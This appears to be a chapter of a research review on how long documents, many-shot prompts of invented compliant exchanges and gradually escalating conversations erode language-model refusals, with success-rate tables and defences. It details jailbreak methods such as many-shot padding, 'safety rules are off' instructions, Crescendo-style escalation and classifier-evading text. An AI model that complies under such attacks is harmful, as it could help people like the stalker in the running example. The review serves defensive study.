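Lu and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and found large drops in safety when they added the documents. Llama-3.1-8B responded safely to 74.2% of the instructions alone but only 13.4% with a document. GPT-4o fell from 73.7% to 40.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 94.0% to 76.8%.

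Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because a case with a document counts as safe only if the model answers safely in both positions. A model gets one chance to fail on the short version and two on the long one. If *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the shares of safe answers in the two positions, the share of cases that are safe in both must satisfy

$$s_{\text{both}} \ge s_1 + s_2 - 1$$

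If the documents had no effect, Llama-3.1-8B would have been safe 74.2% of the time in each position, and so safe in both at least 48.4% of the time. Lu and colleagues observed only 13.4%, so the documents did make it less safe. GPT-4o mini was safe on 64.2% of the instructions alone, which gives a minimum of 28.4%. It scored 37.1%, so requiring safety in both positions could account for its entire drop. By this test, ten of the 16 models became less safe, three of them only narrowly, and the results for the other six are inconclusive.

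Lu and colleagues had also chosen each document to match the subject of its instruction. To test whether this mattered, they gave four of the models 400 instructions in four conditions: with no document, with random words, with a document about another kind of harm, and with the original document. All four models were least safe with the original document. Random words and unrelated documents had similar effects. The difference between related and unrelated text was larger for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini than for the two Llama models, which lost much of their safety with any kind of text.

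A further test with 200 instructions used shortened documents that kept the most relevant paragraphs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words, then barely changed as the text grew to over 8,000 words. Most of the drop in safety for these two models therefore came from about a page of related text rather than from the length of the input. The Llama models kept becoming less safe as the text grew.

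Shah and colleagues also found that related text weakened Llama-3.1-8B's safety far more than irrelevant web-page code did. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that length itself is a main cause of the loss of safety. They suggest that a model largely ignores irrelevant text, whereas related text draws its attention away from the harmful request. Lu and colleagues add that related text may lead the model to recall harmful knowledge. In one of their examples, GPT-4o mini refused an instruction given alone but complied when a document accompanied it, and listed methods of attack that the document didn't mention. Neither explanation has direct evidence. Unrelated text isn't always harmless, since even meaningless repetition can weaken refusal when it imitates a prompt full of examples of compliance.

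The subject of the dispatch notes may therefore be a bigger risk than their length. The notes are full of names, streets and the hours when people are at home, which is the kind of information the user wants about the former partner. A test that used only novels as padding could miss the effect.

When Lu and colleagues added an instruction to put safety ahead of helpfulness, GPT-4o's safety score with documents rose from 40.4% to 95.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 13.4% to 84.4%. The models were therefore able to recognise the problem in many of the cases they had failed. However, the benchmark has no harmless instructions, so these scores don't show how often the reminder would make the models refuse legitimate requests. Some of the benchmark's "unsafe" instructions are also debatable, such as one to rewrite an article to claim that all wars are just.

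### After a long harmless conversation

A long conversation differs from a long document because the model has written half of it. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, asked seven models harmful questions at different points in harmless conversations. In most of the conversations, the model played a fictional character, such as the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt. Some were interviews with the character, and others were made up of ordinary requests from real users, such as planning a trip to Lyon or finding a shortbread recipe. The conversations ran to just over 100 rounds, each with one user message and one reply, and the longest was 110,000 tokens.

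The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points, including the start, and added a question from XSTest. This test set contains harmful questions and harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a neighbour and how to kill a Python script. The harmful question was always the last thing the model read, and nothing earlier in the conversation hinted at it.

At every conversation length tested, models playing a character refused more of the harmful questions after the conversation than at the start. At first they refused fewer than the same models without a character, but the gap closed as the conversation went on. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about causing pain at the start but refused it after 102 rounds. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that the models gradually stopped behaving like their characters, perhaps because the growing conversation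 diluted the description of their role.

After 100 harmless rounds, these models still detected an explicit harmful question. Their safety improved because a role that had made them less safe lost its influence, so the result doesn't show that long conversations make an ordinary chatbot safer. A developer's warning at the start of a conversation could lose its influence in the same way, which would make a model less safe, but this experiment didn't test that.

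The improvement needs a control because, in the interviews, the models also refused more of the harmless questions as the conversation grew. In the conversations made of ordinary requests, they refused fewer harmless questions than at the start. Gemma 3 27B, playing a witch, first answered a question about staging a massacre for a television show, then refused it after 102 rounds. The scoring is also crude in places. It counts any reply to a harmful question as a failure unless the reply contains an explicit refusal, and the harmful questions include "What kind of drug is crack?"

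A hostile conversation history has a very different effect from a harmless one. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept asking for harmful help, and the share of safe replies fell from nearly all at the start to about 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation. It stayed low even when more of the user's individual messages looked safe. The paper notes that this doesn't prove the accumulated text is the only cause, since a message that looks safe can still pursue the earlier goal. But the contrast with 100 rounds of recipes and travel plans suggests that the content of a conversation matters more than its length.

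### Newer models

These percentages are a poor guide to current models, because most come from small or old models and the largest changes were in the small ones. Shah and colleagues tested the effect of position on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and on an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In tests by Hadeliya and colleagues, refusals rose most in GPT-4.1-nano, while GPT-5's high refusal rate held steady.

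In a more recent paper, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 100 harmful requests. In one condition, they placed the complete request at a random point in the text of an old book and ended the input with a neutral question about the inserted material. In the others, they split the request into pieces that the model had to combine to work out the harmful purpose. The table shows the percentage of safe responses, with the split versions averaged.

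| Model | Stated, no padding | Stated, 16,000 tokens | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no padding | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 96 | 96 | 35 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 96 | 92 | 36 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 55 | 27 | 6 |
| Average of all 15 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 56 | 42 |

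When the request was stated in full, adding 64,000 tokens of unrelated text made little difference to most models. Six of the 15 stayed at 100%. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%, which alone accounts for more than half of the drop in the average and shows that a fairly recent model can still lose much of its safety when unrelated text is added.

These figures probably overstate the models' safety a little. Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if the judge gave it the maximum score of 5, so a reply with prohibited content that didn't quite fulfil the request counted as safe. A model could also pass by failing to find the request. When the inserted request was harmless, the small open model GPT-oss-20b answered it correctly 95% of the time without padding, but only 75% of the time with 64,000 tokens of it. Its 99% safety score on harmful requests at that length may therefore include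 some requests that it missed.

Having to infer the purpose lowered the average by 44 points without any padding, and adding 64,000 tokens of padding lowered it by another 14. The three models that the researchers checked answered almost all of the equivalent harmless requests correctly when these were split in the same way, so they were generally able to put the pieces together. This matters for the case of the user whose delivery plan gradually comes to focus on one woman.

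Tests on newer models leave gaps. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out prohibited actions in only 2% of the adversarial conversations in the workplace benchmark by Asif and colleagues, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of harmless text. Shah and colleagues report that in early experiments, OpenAI's o3 refused a harmful task when asked directly but was more likely to comply when the same request was part of a long agent history. They give no figures, and an agent history differs from padding because it is full of the agent's own earlier actions. The longest inputs Fu and colleagues used would fill about a sixteenth of a million-token context window.

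Current models will probably refuse most explicit harmful requests at the end of a long, unrelated text. This is much less certain for related text, for inputs of several hundred thousand tokens, and for untested models. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash come from the same company and generation, but at 64,000 tokens one responded safely to 96% of the stated requests and the other to 55%.

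## Testing long inputs full of examples of compliance

A many-shot prompt puts a harmful request after a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Suppose the user searching for a former partner replaces the dispatch notes with 200 invented exchanges in which an assistant gives out strangers' home addresses, then asks for the former partner's address. The final request is as explicit as before, and a model would probably refuse it if it came alone. But models from 2023 often complied with such requests when they followed enough examples.

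In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested this attack mainly on Claude 2.0, sending each invented dialogue as a single message. The table shows the percentage of the model's responses that were harmful.

| Type of request | 8 examples | 32 examples | 128 examples | 205 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent or hateful | 0.4 | 3.9 | 28.9 | 39.1 |
| Deception | 1.2 | 18.4 | 51.2 | 72.7 |
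| Discrimination | 0.8 | 8.2 | 64.5 | 67.6 |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 0.0 | 11.7 | 39.8 | 57.4 |

The longest prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the rates were still rising. In another test, the examples showed an assistant insulting people who asked harmless questions. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about eight examples and more than 90% of the time after 256. A third test used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. About 128 examples were enough to make all five tested models (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) give the malign answer almost every time.

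Some of the team repeated the attack on HarmBench with separate code. With 128 examples, it succeeded on 31% of the requests to Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack in that benchmark.

The subject of the examples also mattered. When Anil and colleagues asked for help with deception after giving only examples of discrimination, the attack failed, but it worked about as well as usual when the examples came from every category except deception. Only a varied set seems to teach the model that the assistant answers anything, not just one kind of question.

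### The power law

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. If a dispatcher pastes in five addresses rewritten in the company's format, the model will usually rewrite a sixth the same way. A many-shot prompt appears to exploit this ability by giving the model a pattern of compliance to continue.

Anil and colleagues measured the probability that a model assigns to a particular harmful reply after *n* examples. Averaged over many requests, it follows a power law:

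$$-\log P(\text{harmful reply}) \approx C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The logarithm is the natural one, so the left side is zero when the reply is certain and grows as the reply becomes less likely. *C* sets how unlikely the reply is when there are few examples, and the exponent *α* sets how quickly further examples make it likely. *K* is a floor that no number of examples can get below. If *K* is zero, taking logarithms again gives a straight line:

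$$\log(-\log P) = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

The intercept of this line is log *C* and its slope is −*α*.

In an invented example, the harmful reply is the single word "yes", *C* is 8, *α* is 0.5 and *K* is 0. With 4 examples, the right side of the law is 8/√4 = 4, so the probability of "yes" is *e*<sup>−4</sup>, or about 2%. With 64 examples it is *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or 37%, and with 256 it is *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 61%. Suppose that one kind of safety training doubles *C*, while another leaves *C* unchanged and reduces *α* to zero.

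| Examples | Original | *C* doubled | *α* reduced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 0.03% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 0.03% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 0.03% |

When *C* doubles, an attacker needs 2<sup>1/*α*</sup> times as many examples to reach the same probability, which is four times as many if *α* is 1/2. When *α* is zero, extra examples don't help. A tester who used only four examples could not tell the two kinds of training apart.

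Real replies are much longer than one word, so their exact wording is always improbable. For the harmful requests to Claude 2.0, the left side of the law was in the hundreds, so the probability of any one reply was practically zero, even though the model often complied with different wording. The law therefore describes how the attack strengthens but doesn't give its success rate.

The same kind of curve appeared in six sets of harmless questions, which is the main evidence that the attack works through in-context learning. If so, developers may find it hard to remove the weakness without also making the model worse at learning from useful examples.

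Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer examples because their exponents were larger. But for an older family of models, a formula in which size changed only the constant term fitted results on general-knowledge and arithmetic questions well, so larger models learned no faster from each added example on those questions.

### What training changed

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised the intercept and left the exponent about the same. They then used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good replies, and reinforcement learning to train models specifically to give harmless replies to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples. In tests with more examples, the intercept had again risen, but the exponent had barely changed. As with the doubled *C* in the invented example, the trained model is safer at any given length, but a long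 enough prompt still elicits a harmful reply.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes this training as having "merely delayed" the jailbreak. The delay could be enough if the context window were too short to hold the extra examples, but the longest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more by April 2024. In the invented example, a 250-fold increase in length would cancel out a 16-fold increase in *C*. Attackers can also reduce the number of examples they need by combining them with another jailbreak.

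Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, explain the delay differently. In their account, a model starts with a prior probability for each kind of text it might be continuing, and each example shifts those probabilities. In the simplest case, the assistant in the text either complies with everything or refuses what it should. If the prior probabilities are *ρ*<sub>c</sub> and *ρ*<sub>r</sub>, and each example is *k* times as likely to come from the complying assistant, then the odds after *n* examples are

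$$\frac{P(\text{complying} \mid n)}{P(\text{refusing} \mid n)} = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_r}\,k^{\,n}$$

Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its instruction and safety training. They found that training had made harmful behaviour less likely at the outset but no harder to learn from examples. Suppose training cuts the odds of compliance before any examples by a factor of 1,000, and each example doubles the odds. Ten more examples would then undo the training, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024.

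The two laws predict different delays. Under the power law, training multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs, while under the two-assistant version of the Bayesian law, it adds a fixed number. Both laws fitted the data about equally well, but in small models trained on artificial text, the Bayesian law better predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) later got a better result from fine-tuning. It studied Llama-3.1-8B, which uses role markers to separate the user's messages from its own. An attacker who can insert those markers can make the invented replies look like the model's own. Software can strip the markers from user input, so the attacker must use makeshift labels instead. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations, including ordinary chats and many-shot prompts that ended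 in a proper reply. Half of the many-shot prompts used the real markers and half makeshift labels.

After 48 examples of insults, the original model replied appropriately only 3% or 4% of the time, depending on the judge, while the fine-tuned model did so at least 97% of the time. On one set of harmful questions, fine-tuning raised the share of appropriate replies from about 55% to 98%. Stripping the markers alone stopped nearly all failures on the three sets of harmful questions, but raised the share of appropriate replies to insults only to between 27% and 46%. Fine-tuning also flattened the slope, and in some tests extra examples no longer helped the attacker.

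Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result to the makeshift labels they included. Prompt length may explain as much of it. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 insults or 49 harmful exchanges and never tested beyond 48. Their results show that a model can resist prompts as long as those in its training, but not that it can resist longer ones. For one set of harmful questions, they project that failures would begin at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times the context window they used but a small fraction of current ones.

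The fine-tuned model did not become more likely to refuse harmless requests, and it could still learn a new task from examples. But in long, ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one.

### Changing the prompt

A company can also add text to a prompt before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues placed 20 harmful questions with refusals in front of a prompt with 205 examples of compliance. This lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. A written warning at both the beginning and the end of the prompt lowered it to 2%. They didn't test whether the warning made the model refuse harmless requests, or how much each of its two parts contributed to the drop.

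The part at the end may have mattered more. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a single harmful question with a refusal to prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. The attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without this addition, 58.0% with it at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it after the user's question. Placing it at the end barely changed how often the model refused harmless questions in XSTest, from 9.0% to 9.2%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the 63.5% comes from prompts with 32 or 64 examples, but the differences between the positions are too large for this to matter much.

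The researchers also looked for a cause inside the model. They recorded its internal activations at the end of a fixed harmful question and compared them with those for ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. After one example of compliance, the activations resembled those for harmful prompts. After 16 examples they resembled those for harmless prompts, and at 2, 4 and 8 examples they lay in between, in order. Chen and colleagues interpret this drift as a kind of temporary fine-tuning, in which *N* examples shift the activations *Z* for a question *x* by roughly

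$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *η* is the step size, and 𝓛<sub>*i*</sub> measures how badly the model predicts the harmful reply in example *i*. The sum adds up the effects that training on each example would have.

The drift is real evidence, but this formula doesn't explain it. Dividing by *N* turns the sum into an average, which doesn't grow as similar examples accumulate, so the step size would have to grow with *N* to produce the drift. The formula can't explain the defence either. These models process text in order, so the activations for a question depend only on the question and the text before it, and a refusal placed after the question cannot move them back. The refusal must influence the reply in some other way, perhaps just by being the latest example.

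A separate classifier can also screen the prompt. In *Rapid Response* (2024), one such classifier blocked every plain many-shot prompt, but the attack got past it when the researchers added text aimed at the classifier itself.

### Examples or length

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that the length of the input matters more than the examples' content. They chose 50 harmful requests that models refused when given them alone, and tested several Llama and Qwen models on these requests in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

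When the input began with an ordinary instruction followed by harmful examples, the attack rarely worked until the input was nearly full. Between 256 and 512 examples, the success rate jumped from 4% to 78% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 10% to 92% for Qwen2.5-7B, but stayed at zero for Llama-3.1-8B. In a direct comparison, Kim and colleagues found that harmful replies became steadily more probable for Llama-3.1-8B while its success rate stayed near zero. A steady rise in the probability of a harmful reply can therefore accompany a sudden rise in successful attacks or no rise at all.

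The remaining tests opened with an instruction claiming that the model's safety rules were off. To separate the effect of length from that of the number of examples, the researchers filled the same window with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. Llama-3.1-70B complied with 80% to 88% of the requests in all three cases, but with only 4% when 128 medium examples filled a quarter of the window. This supports their view that length matters more than the number of examples. However, the model complied with 68% of requests after 128 short examples, which took up only about 8,000 tokens, so compliance did not simply rise with length.

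They then replaced the harmful examples with other material. These are the success rates at about 128,000 tokens, in percent:

| Text before the request | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the instruction | 3 | 10 |
| Varied harmful examples | 85 | 87 |
| Varied harmless examples | 33 | 71 |
| One harmful example, repeated | 79 | 4 |
| One harmless example, repeated | 85 | 8 |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 76 | 10 |
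| Meaningless continuous text | 95 | 18 |
| Essays | 15 | 68 |

For Llama-3.1-70B, meaningless text and repetition worked about as well as harmful examples. In-context learning can't easily explain this, because meaningless continuous text contains no examples of an assistant complying. It can more easily explain why harmless examples worked, since they contain hundreds of answers and few if any refusals, and a model could still learn from them that this assistant always answers.

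But length alone doesn't explain the table either, since every row except the first has about the same length. Repetition and meaningless questions had no effect on the attack's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B, while varied examples and essays raised it sharply. With essays, Llama-3.1-70B complied with 91% of the requests at about 8,000 tokens but only 15% at 128,000. The attack's success rate against Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 14% to under 1% as repeated harmful examples accumulated.

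The examples in these tests may also have been weaker than those in other studies. Kim and colleagues labelled the speakers with ordinary words. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, makeshift labels made harmful questions and answers almost useless against Llama-3.1-8B. That could be why Kim and colleagues saw no effect of harmful examples on the same model, although the two studies also used different requests.

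In-context learning best explains why more examples help, why varied subjects worked better than a narrow one in Anil and colleagues' experiments, and why the same curve appears in harmless tasks. It also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that harmful examples weakened Llama-3.1-8B, before its instruction training, more than harmless examples did. A general weakness in long inputs better explains the failures with meaningless text and the sudden jump near the end of the window. The tests don't show whether meaningless text would cause failures without the instruction to drop the safety rules. A tester can separate the two explanations by comparing examples of compliance with equally long meaningless text, both with and without that instruction.

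### How newer models do

More recent models resist plain many-shot prompts much better than Claude 2.0 did. In tests by Chen and colleagues without any added defence, prompts with 32 examples succeeded about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Prompts with 256 examples succeeded 10.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3. Adding one refusal after the user's question reduced the rate to below 5% for all four models. Chen and colleagues don't report rates for the same requests without examples, so some of the requests may have succeeded without them.

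These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are no longer the strongest. A million-token window could hold about 4,000 examples of the medium length that Kim and colleagues used, far more than any of these studies tried on a leading commercial model. If training has only raised the intercept, prompts of that size might still work. But developers may have since improved their training or added classifiers that would catch hundreds of harmful exchanges in one message.

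An attacker might no longer use such a conspicuous prompt. Chen and colleagues also tested Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, against GPT-4o. It succeeded on 46% of the HarmBench requests and all the requests in a second collection, while the many-shot prompts succeeded on about 10% of each. The gap is large, although the comparison slightly favors Crescendo because it had extra attempts.

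## Testing conversations whose purpose emerges over several turns

Crescendo, the multi-turn attack that did much better than many-shot prompts against GPT-4o, looks like an ordinary conversation. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced it in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The attacker starts with a general question that a model would answer for anyone, then asks for a little more in each message, often referring to the model's previous reply, so no single message has to state the goal. Researchers call this gradual escalation and have since automated it and built many variants.

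A conversation that moves from a parcel route to one woman's address can follow the same course whether or not the user planned it. Because the model's replies become part of its next input, the context window fills with reasonable questions and helpful answers. Li and colleagues suggest that a late request then looks as legitimate as the earlier ones. Other proposed causes of compliance are a bias towards recent text and a tendency to stay consistent with earlier answers. Of the 45 published multi-turn methods that Li and colleagues classified, 28 can be recognised only by reading the whole conversation.

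Compared with a single request, an escalating conversation contains more text, gives the attacker more attempts, and spreads the purpose over several messages. The right defence depends on which of these makes the attack succeed. If it is the amount of text, training on longer inputs should help. If it is the number of attempts, a company could limit retries or flag users who keep rewording a refused request. If it is the spreading of the purpose, the model has to judge the conversation as a whole, even when it is short.

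### Escalation compared with persistence

Li and colleagues tried to separate these causes by putting 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to four models in three ways. In the first, they asked once. In the second, they reworded the request up to ten times after refusals in the same conversation, without adding any harmless context. In the third, they used Foot-In-The-Door, a ten-turn escalating attack named after the persuasion technique of winning a small favour before asking for a large one. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5, and a request counted as a success if any reply scored at least 4. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded.

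| Model | Asked once | Persistence | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34 | 37 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43 | 45 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 18 | 71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 9 | 44 |

Persistence added between two and six points, which could be chance with 100 requests. Escalation scored at least 35 points higher than persistence on every model. Sending more messages therefore had little effect by itself, and Li and colleagues conclude that how the conversation is organised has an effect beyond that of its length.

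The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of length, though. Both kinds of conversation had the same limit on turns, but refusals are usually much shorter than answers. A model that refuses ten times has probably produced less text than one that has answered several harmless questions at length, and the subject of the text is also different.

The scoring may also favour escalation. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, most of Foot-In-The-Door's apparent success against GPT-5 came from a lenient judge. Li and colleagues used a different judge, so their figures may be less inflated. But a failed direct request usually ends in a plain refusal, which is easy to score, whereas a failed escalation may end in a long answer on a related subject. A lenient judge would add more false successes to the last column than to the others. GPT-4o also judged its own replies in one row of the table.

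A second experiment held the number of turns fixed. It used seven open models and 50 requests from AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests. Before each request, the attacker asked questions that the researchers had labelled by how harmful they were. In one version the questions became steadily more harmful, in another they stayed mild, and in a third they came in no particular order.

The mild questions worked as well as escalation on two versions of Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, with success rates of 96% on the smaller and 100% on the larger. On three other models, they came within ten percentage points of escalation. But escalation did much better on Llama-3 (82% versus 46%) and Gemma-2-9B (72% versus 48%). Li and colleagues write that escalation was strongest on all the models, but it only tied with the mild questions on Vicuna. Those ties may be unreliable, because the average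 harm scores also match to two decimal places on both Vicuna models, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

If the ties are real, a few mild questions leading up to the harmful one were enough for some models. This resembles the finding by Lu and colleagues that about a page of related text accounted for most of GPT-4o's loss of safety. On Llama-3 and Gemma-2-9B, the rising level of harm seems to have had a separate effect. Length alone also can't explain why the order of the questions changed the results sharply on some models and hardly at all on others.

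Two further experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that the number of attempts and the organisation of the conversation both matter. They tested an attack that approaches each goal by several separate routes. Its success rate rose as they increased the number of routes from one to five, then began to level off. Extra attempts would produce this pattern, since one success is enough. When they kept three routes but removed the reasoning that linked one question to the next, the success rate dropped substantially.

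The other experiment compared three kinds of attacker, each allowed seven turns and the same number of retries. The first followed a fixed plan, the second chose among plans according to their scores, and the third was a language model that reread the whole conversation before each message. The success rate rose from each kind to the next on all four models tested, from 54% to 64% to 82% on GPT-4o and from 27% to 34% to 47% on Gemini 3.1 Flash. The attackers differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show which differences helped. Still, a test with a scripted user may underestimate how often a user who adapts to the conversation would succeed.

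### The case for simple retries

The opposing view is that multi-turn attacks work mostly because each message gives the attacker another attempt. A model picks each token partly by chance, so it may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (Yang et al., 2025) found that repeated single-turn attempts provide much of the advantage of multi-turn attacks.

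The poor results for persistence in the experiment by Li and colleagues don't necessarily contradict this, because their attacker kept asking in the same conversation, with every earlier refusal still in the context window. In Jordan's experiment and in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, earlier refusals made some models more likely to refuse again. An attacker who opens a new conversation for each attempt avoids this effect.

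As a rough calculation, if ten fresh attempts were independent, a 12% success rate per attempt against GPT-4o would become 72% over ten, compared with 71% under escalation. Against Llama-3.3-70B, 5% would become 40%, compared with 44% under escalation. Against the other two models, ten independent attempts would succeed more often than escalation, at rates of 98% or more.

Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to refuse the same requests each time. In the agent tests by Asif and colleagues, repeated runs added fewer failures than independence would predict. Fresh attempts would probably succeed less often than calculated. For GPT-4o, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18%, the rate for persistence, to the calculated 72%. The share of escalation's advantage explained by the organisation of the conversation would then range from almost all, at 18%, to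 almost none, at 72%.

*M2S* (2025) tested whether jailbreaks need the back-and-forth of a conversation by merging the user's messages from human-written jailbreak conversations into single prompts. The merged prompts often worked at least as well as the originals, even though the model had written no intermediate replies and so had no earlier cooperation to stay consistent with.

This suggests that the pieces of a harmful purpose can be effective without separate turns. It doesn't support the view that only attempts matter, because a merged prompt still contains the purpose in pieces. Similarly, Fu and colleagues found that splitting harmful requests into parts within a single input made models much less safe, even without padding. However, the people who wrote the original jailbreak conversations could adjust each message to the model's last reply. A merged prompt includes whatever they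 learned, so it isn't quite the same as a single message written from scratch.

### Matching the comparison

To settle the dispute, a researcher would give the same models the same requests in an escalating conversation and in four other conditions, each of which keeps some of the conversation's features.

| Condition | What it keeps from the conversation |
|---|---|
| Fresh attempts with identical wording | The number of attempts |
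| Fresh attempts, reworded after each refusal | The attempts and the attacker's chance to learn |
| A harmless conversation on the same subject, then the request | The amount and subject of the text |
| The attacker's messages merged into one prompt | The spread of the purpose, without the model's replies |

If reworded fresh attempts succeed as often as escalation, the conversation adds little for an attacker who can keep starting again. If the harmless conversation succeeds as often as escalation, the related text is enough to weaken the model, and the gradual approach to the goal is unnecessary. If only the merged prompts match escalation, spreading out the purpose matters but the model's earlier cooperation doesn't. If escalation succeeds much more often than the merged prompts, that would point to the model's own replies or the attacker's ability to adapt to them.

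It is hard to decide how many fresh attempts a retrying attacker should get for a fair comparison with a multi-turn conversation. Suppose only the last three messages of a ten-turn conversation ask for anything harmful. Ten fresh attempts would give the retrying attacker ten chances to get a harmful answer, while the other attacker has three. Allowing only three would equalize the chances but ignore the seven messages the other attacker used for preparation. Reporting both comparisons would show whether the conclusion depends on how attempts are counted.

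The judges should not know which condition an answer came from, and an answer should count only if more than one judge accepts it. They should assess everything the attacker has obtained by the end, because the harmful content may be spread over several replies and a judge that scores each reply separately would miss it. The merged prompts should come from conversations chosen before anyone knows which of them succeed. Otherwise, the merged condition would be biased toward the best attacks.

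Small samples are another obstacle. Reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 350 different requests in each condition, or somewhat fewer if every condition uses the same requests. Li and colleagues used 50 or 100 for most comparisons. That was enough to detect the large gap between persistence and escalation, but it would be too few to show whether fresh attempts close the gap completely.

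### A larger set of conversations

Public collections now contain enough harmful requests for a test of that size. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,389 adversarial conversations with 2,665 distinct goals. Each conversation has two to six user messages. They gathered goals and conversations from 14 earlier datasets, removed near-duplicates, and trained language models to write more conversations. They then tested the conversations on five models and kept those that worked.

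Counting distinct goals matters because a large collection can contain little variety. RedQueen, an earlier set, has 56,000 conversations built from 1,400 goals and 40 templates, but Song and colleagues counted only 656 distinct goals after removing those with nearly the same meaning. A model that fails on one goal may fail on dozens of similar conversations, which would make a single weakness look like a general one.

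MultiBreak's attacks succeeded more often than those in the four older multi-turn sets in most of the tests. Its success rate was up to 54.0% higher than the second-best set's on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and up to 34.6% higher on GPT-4.1-mini. Song and colleagues also report that models are much more vulnerable in conversations on some subjects that look safe in single-message tests. A developer who uses single-message tests to choose subjects for more training could therefore miss them.

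These success rates don't estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because the researchers selected conversations for their success. The selection also affects the comparison with older sets, because Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini both helped choose which conversations to keep and scored the final tests. If either judge tends to mistake harmless answers for harmful ones, the process would keep conversations that trigger this error and then count them as successes. Scoring the tests with a judge that wasn't used in the selection would be a better check.

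The user's messages are also fixed in advance. Every model receives the same words, which makes models easy to compare, but the messages can't adapt to what a model writes. If a model responds to the second message by politely offering something else, the third continues as though it had cooperated. MultiBreak is therefore better suited to checking whether a model's safety has worsened between versions than to finding out what a determined user could achieve. It also reports success within one, five and ten attempts, so a researcher could compare its conversations with the same number of fresh single requests.

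### How deployed models do

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes tests that are closer to real use. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and these tests left out the additional production safeguards. Anthropic's policy experts described each simulated user's persona, goals and tactics, and another Claude model wrote that user's messages. A conversation counts as appropriate only if the model behaves well throughout.

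Anthropic tested the model with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before a conversation. The system prompt it used was the near-final one for claude.ai, its consumer site. The table shows the percentage of responses to single messages that were harmless and the percentage of conversations that were appropriate, in the three areas for which the card lists exact figures.

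| Area | Single messages, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Single messages, claude.ai | Conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3 | 60 ± 14 | 100 | 94 ± 7 |
| Child safety | 99.9 | 84 ± 6 | 99.98 | 100 |
| Election integrity | 99.7 | 90 ± 5 | 100 | 88 ± 6 |

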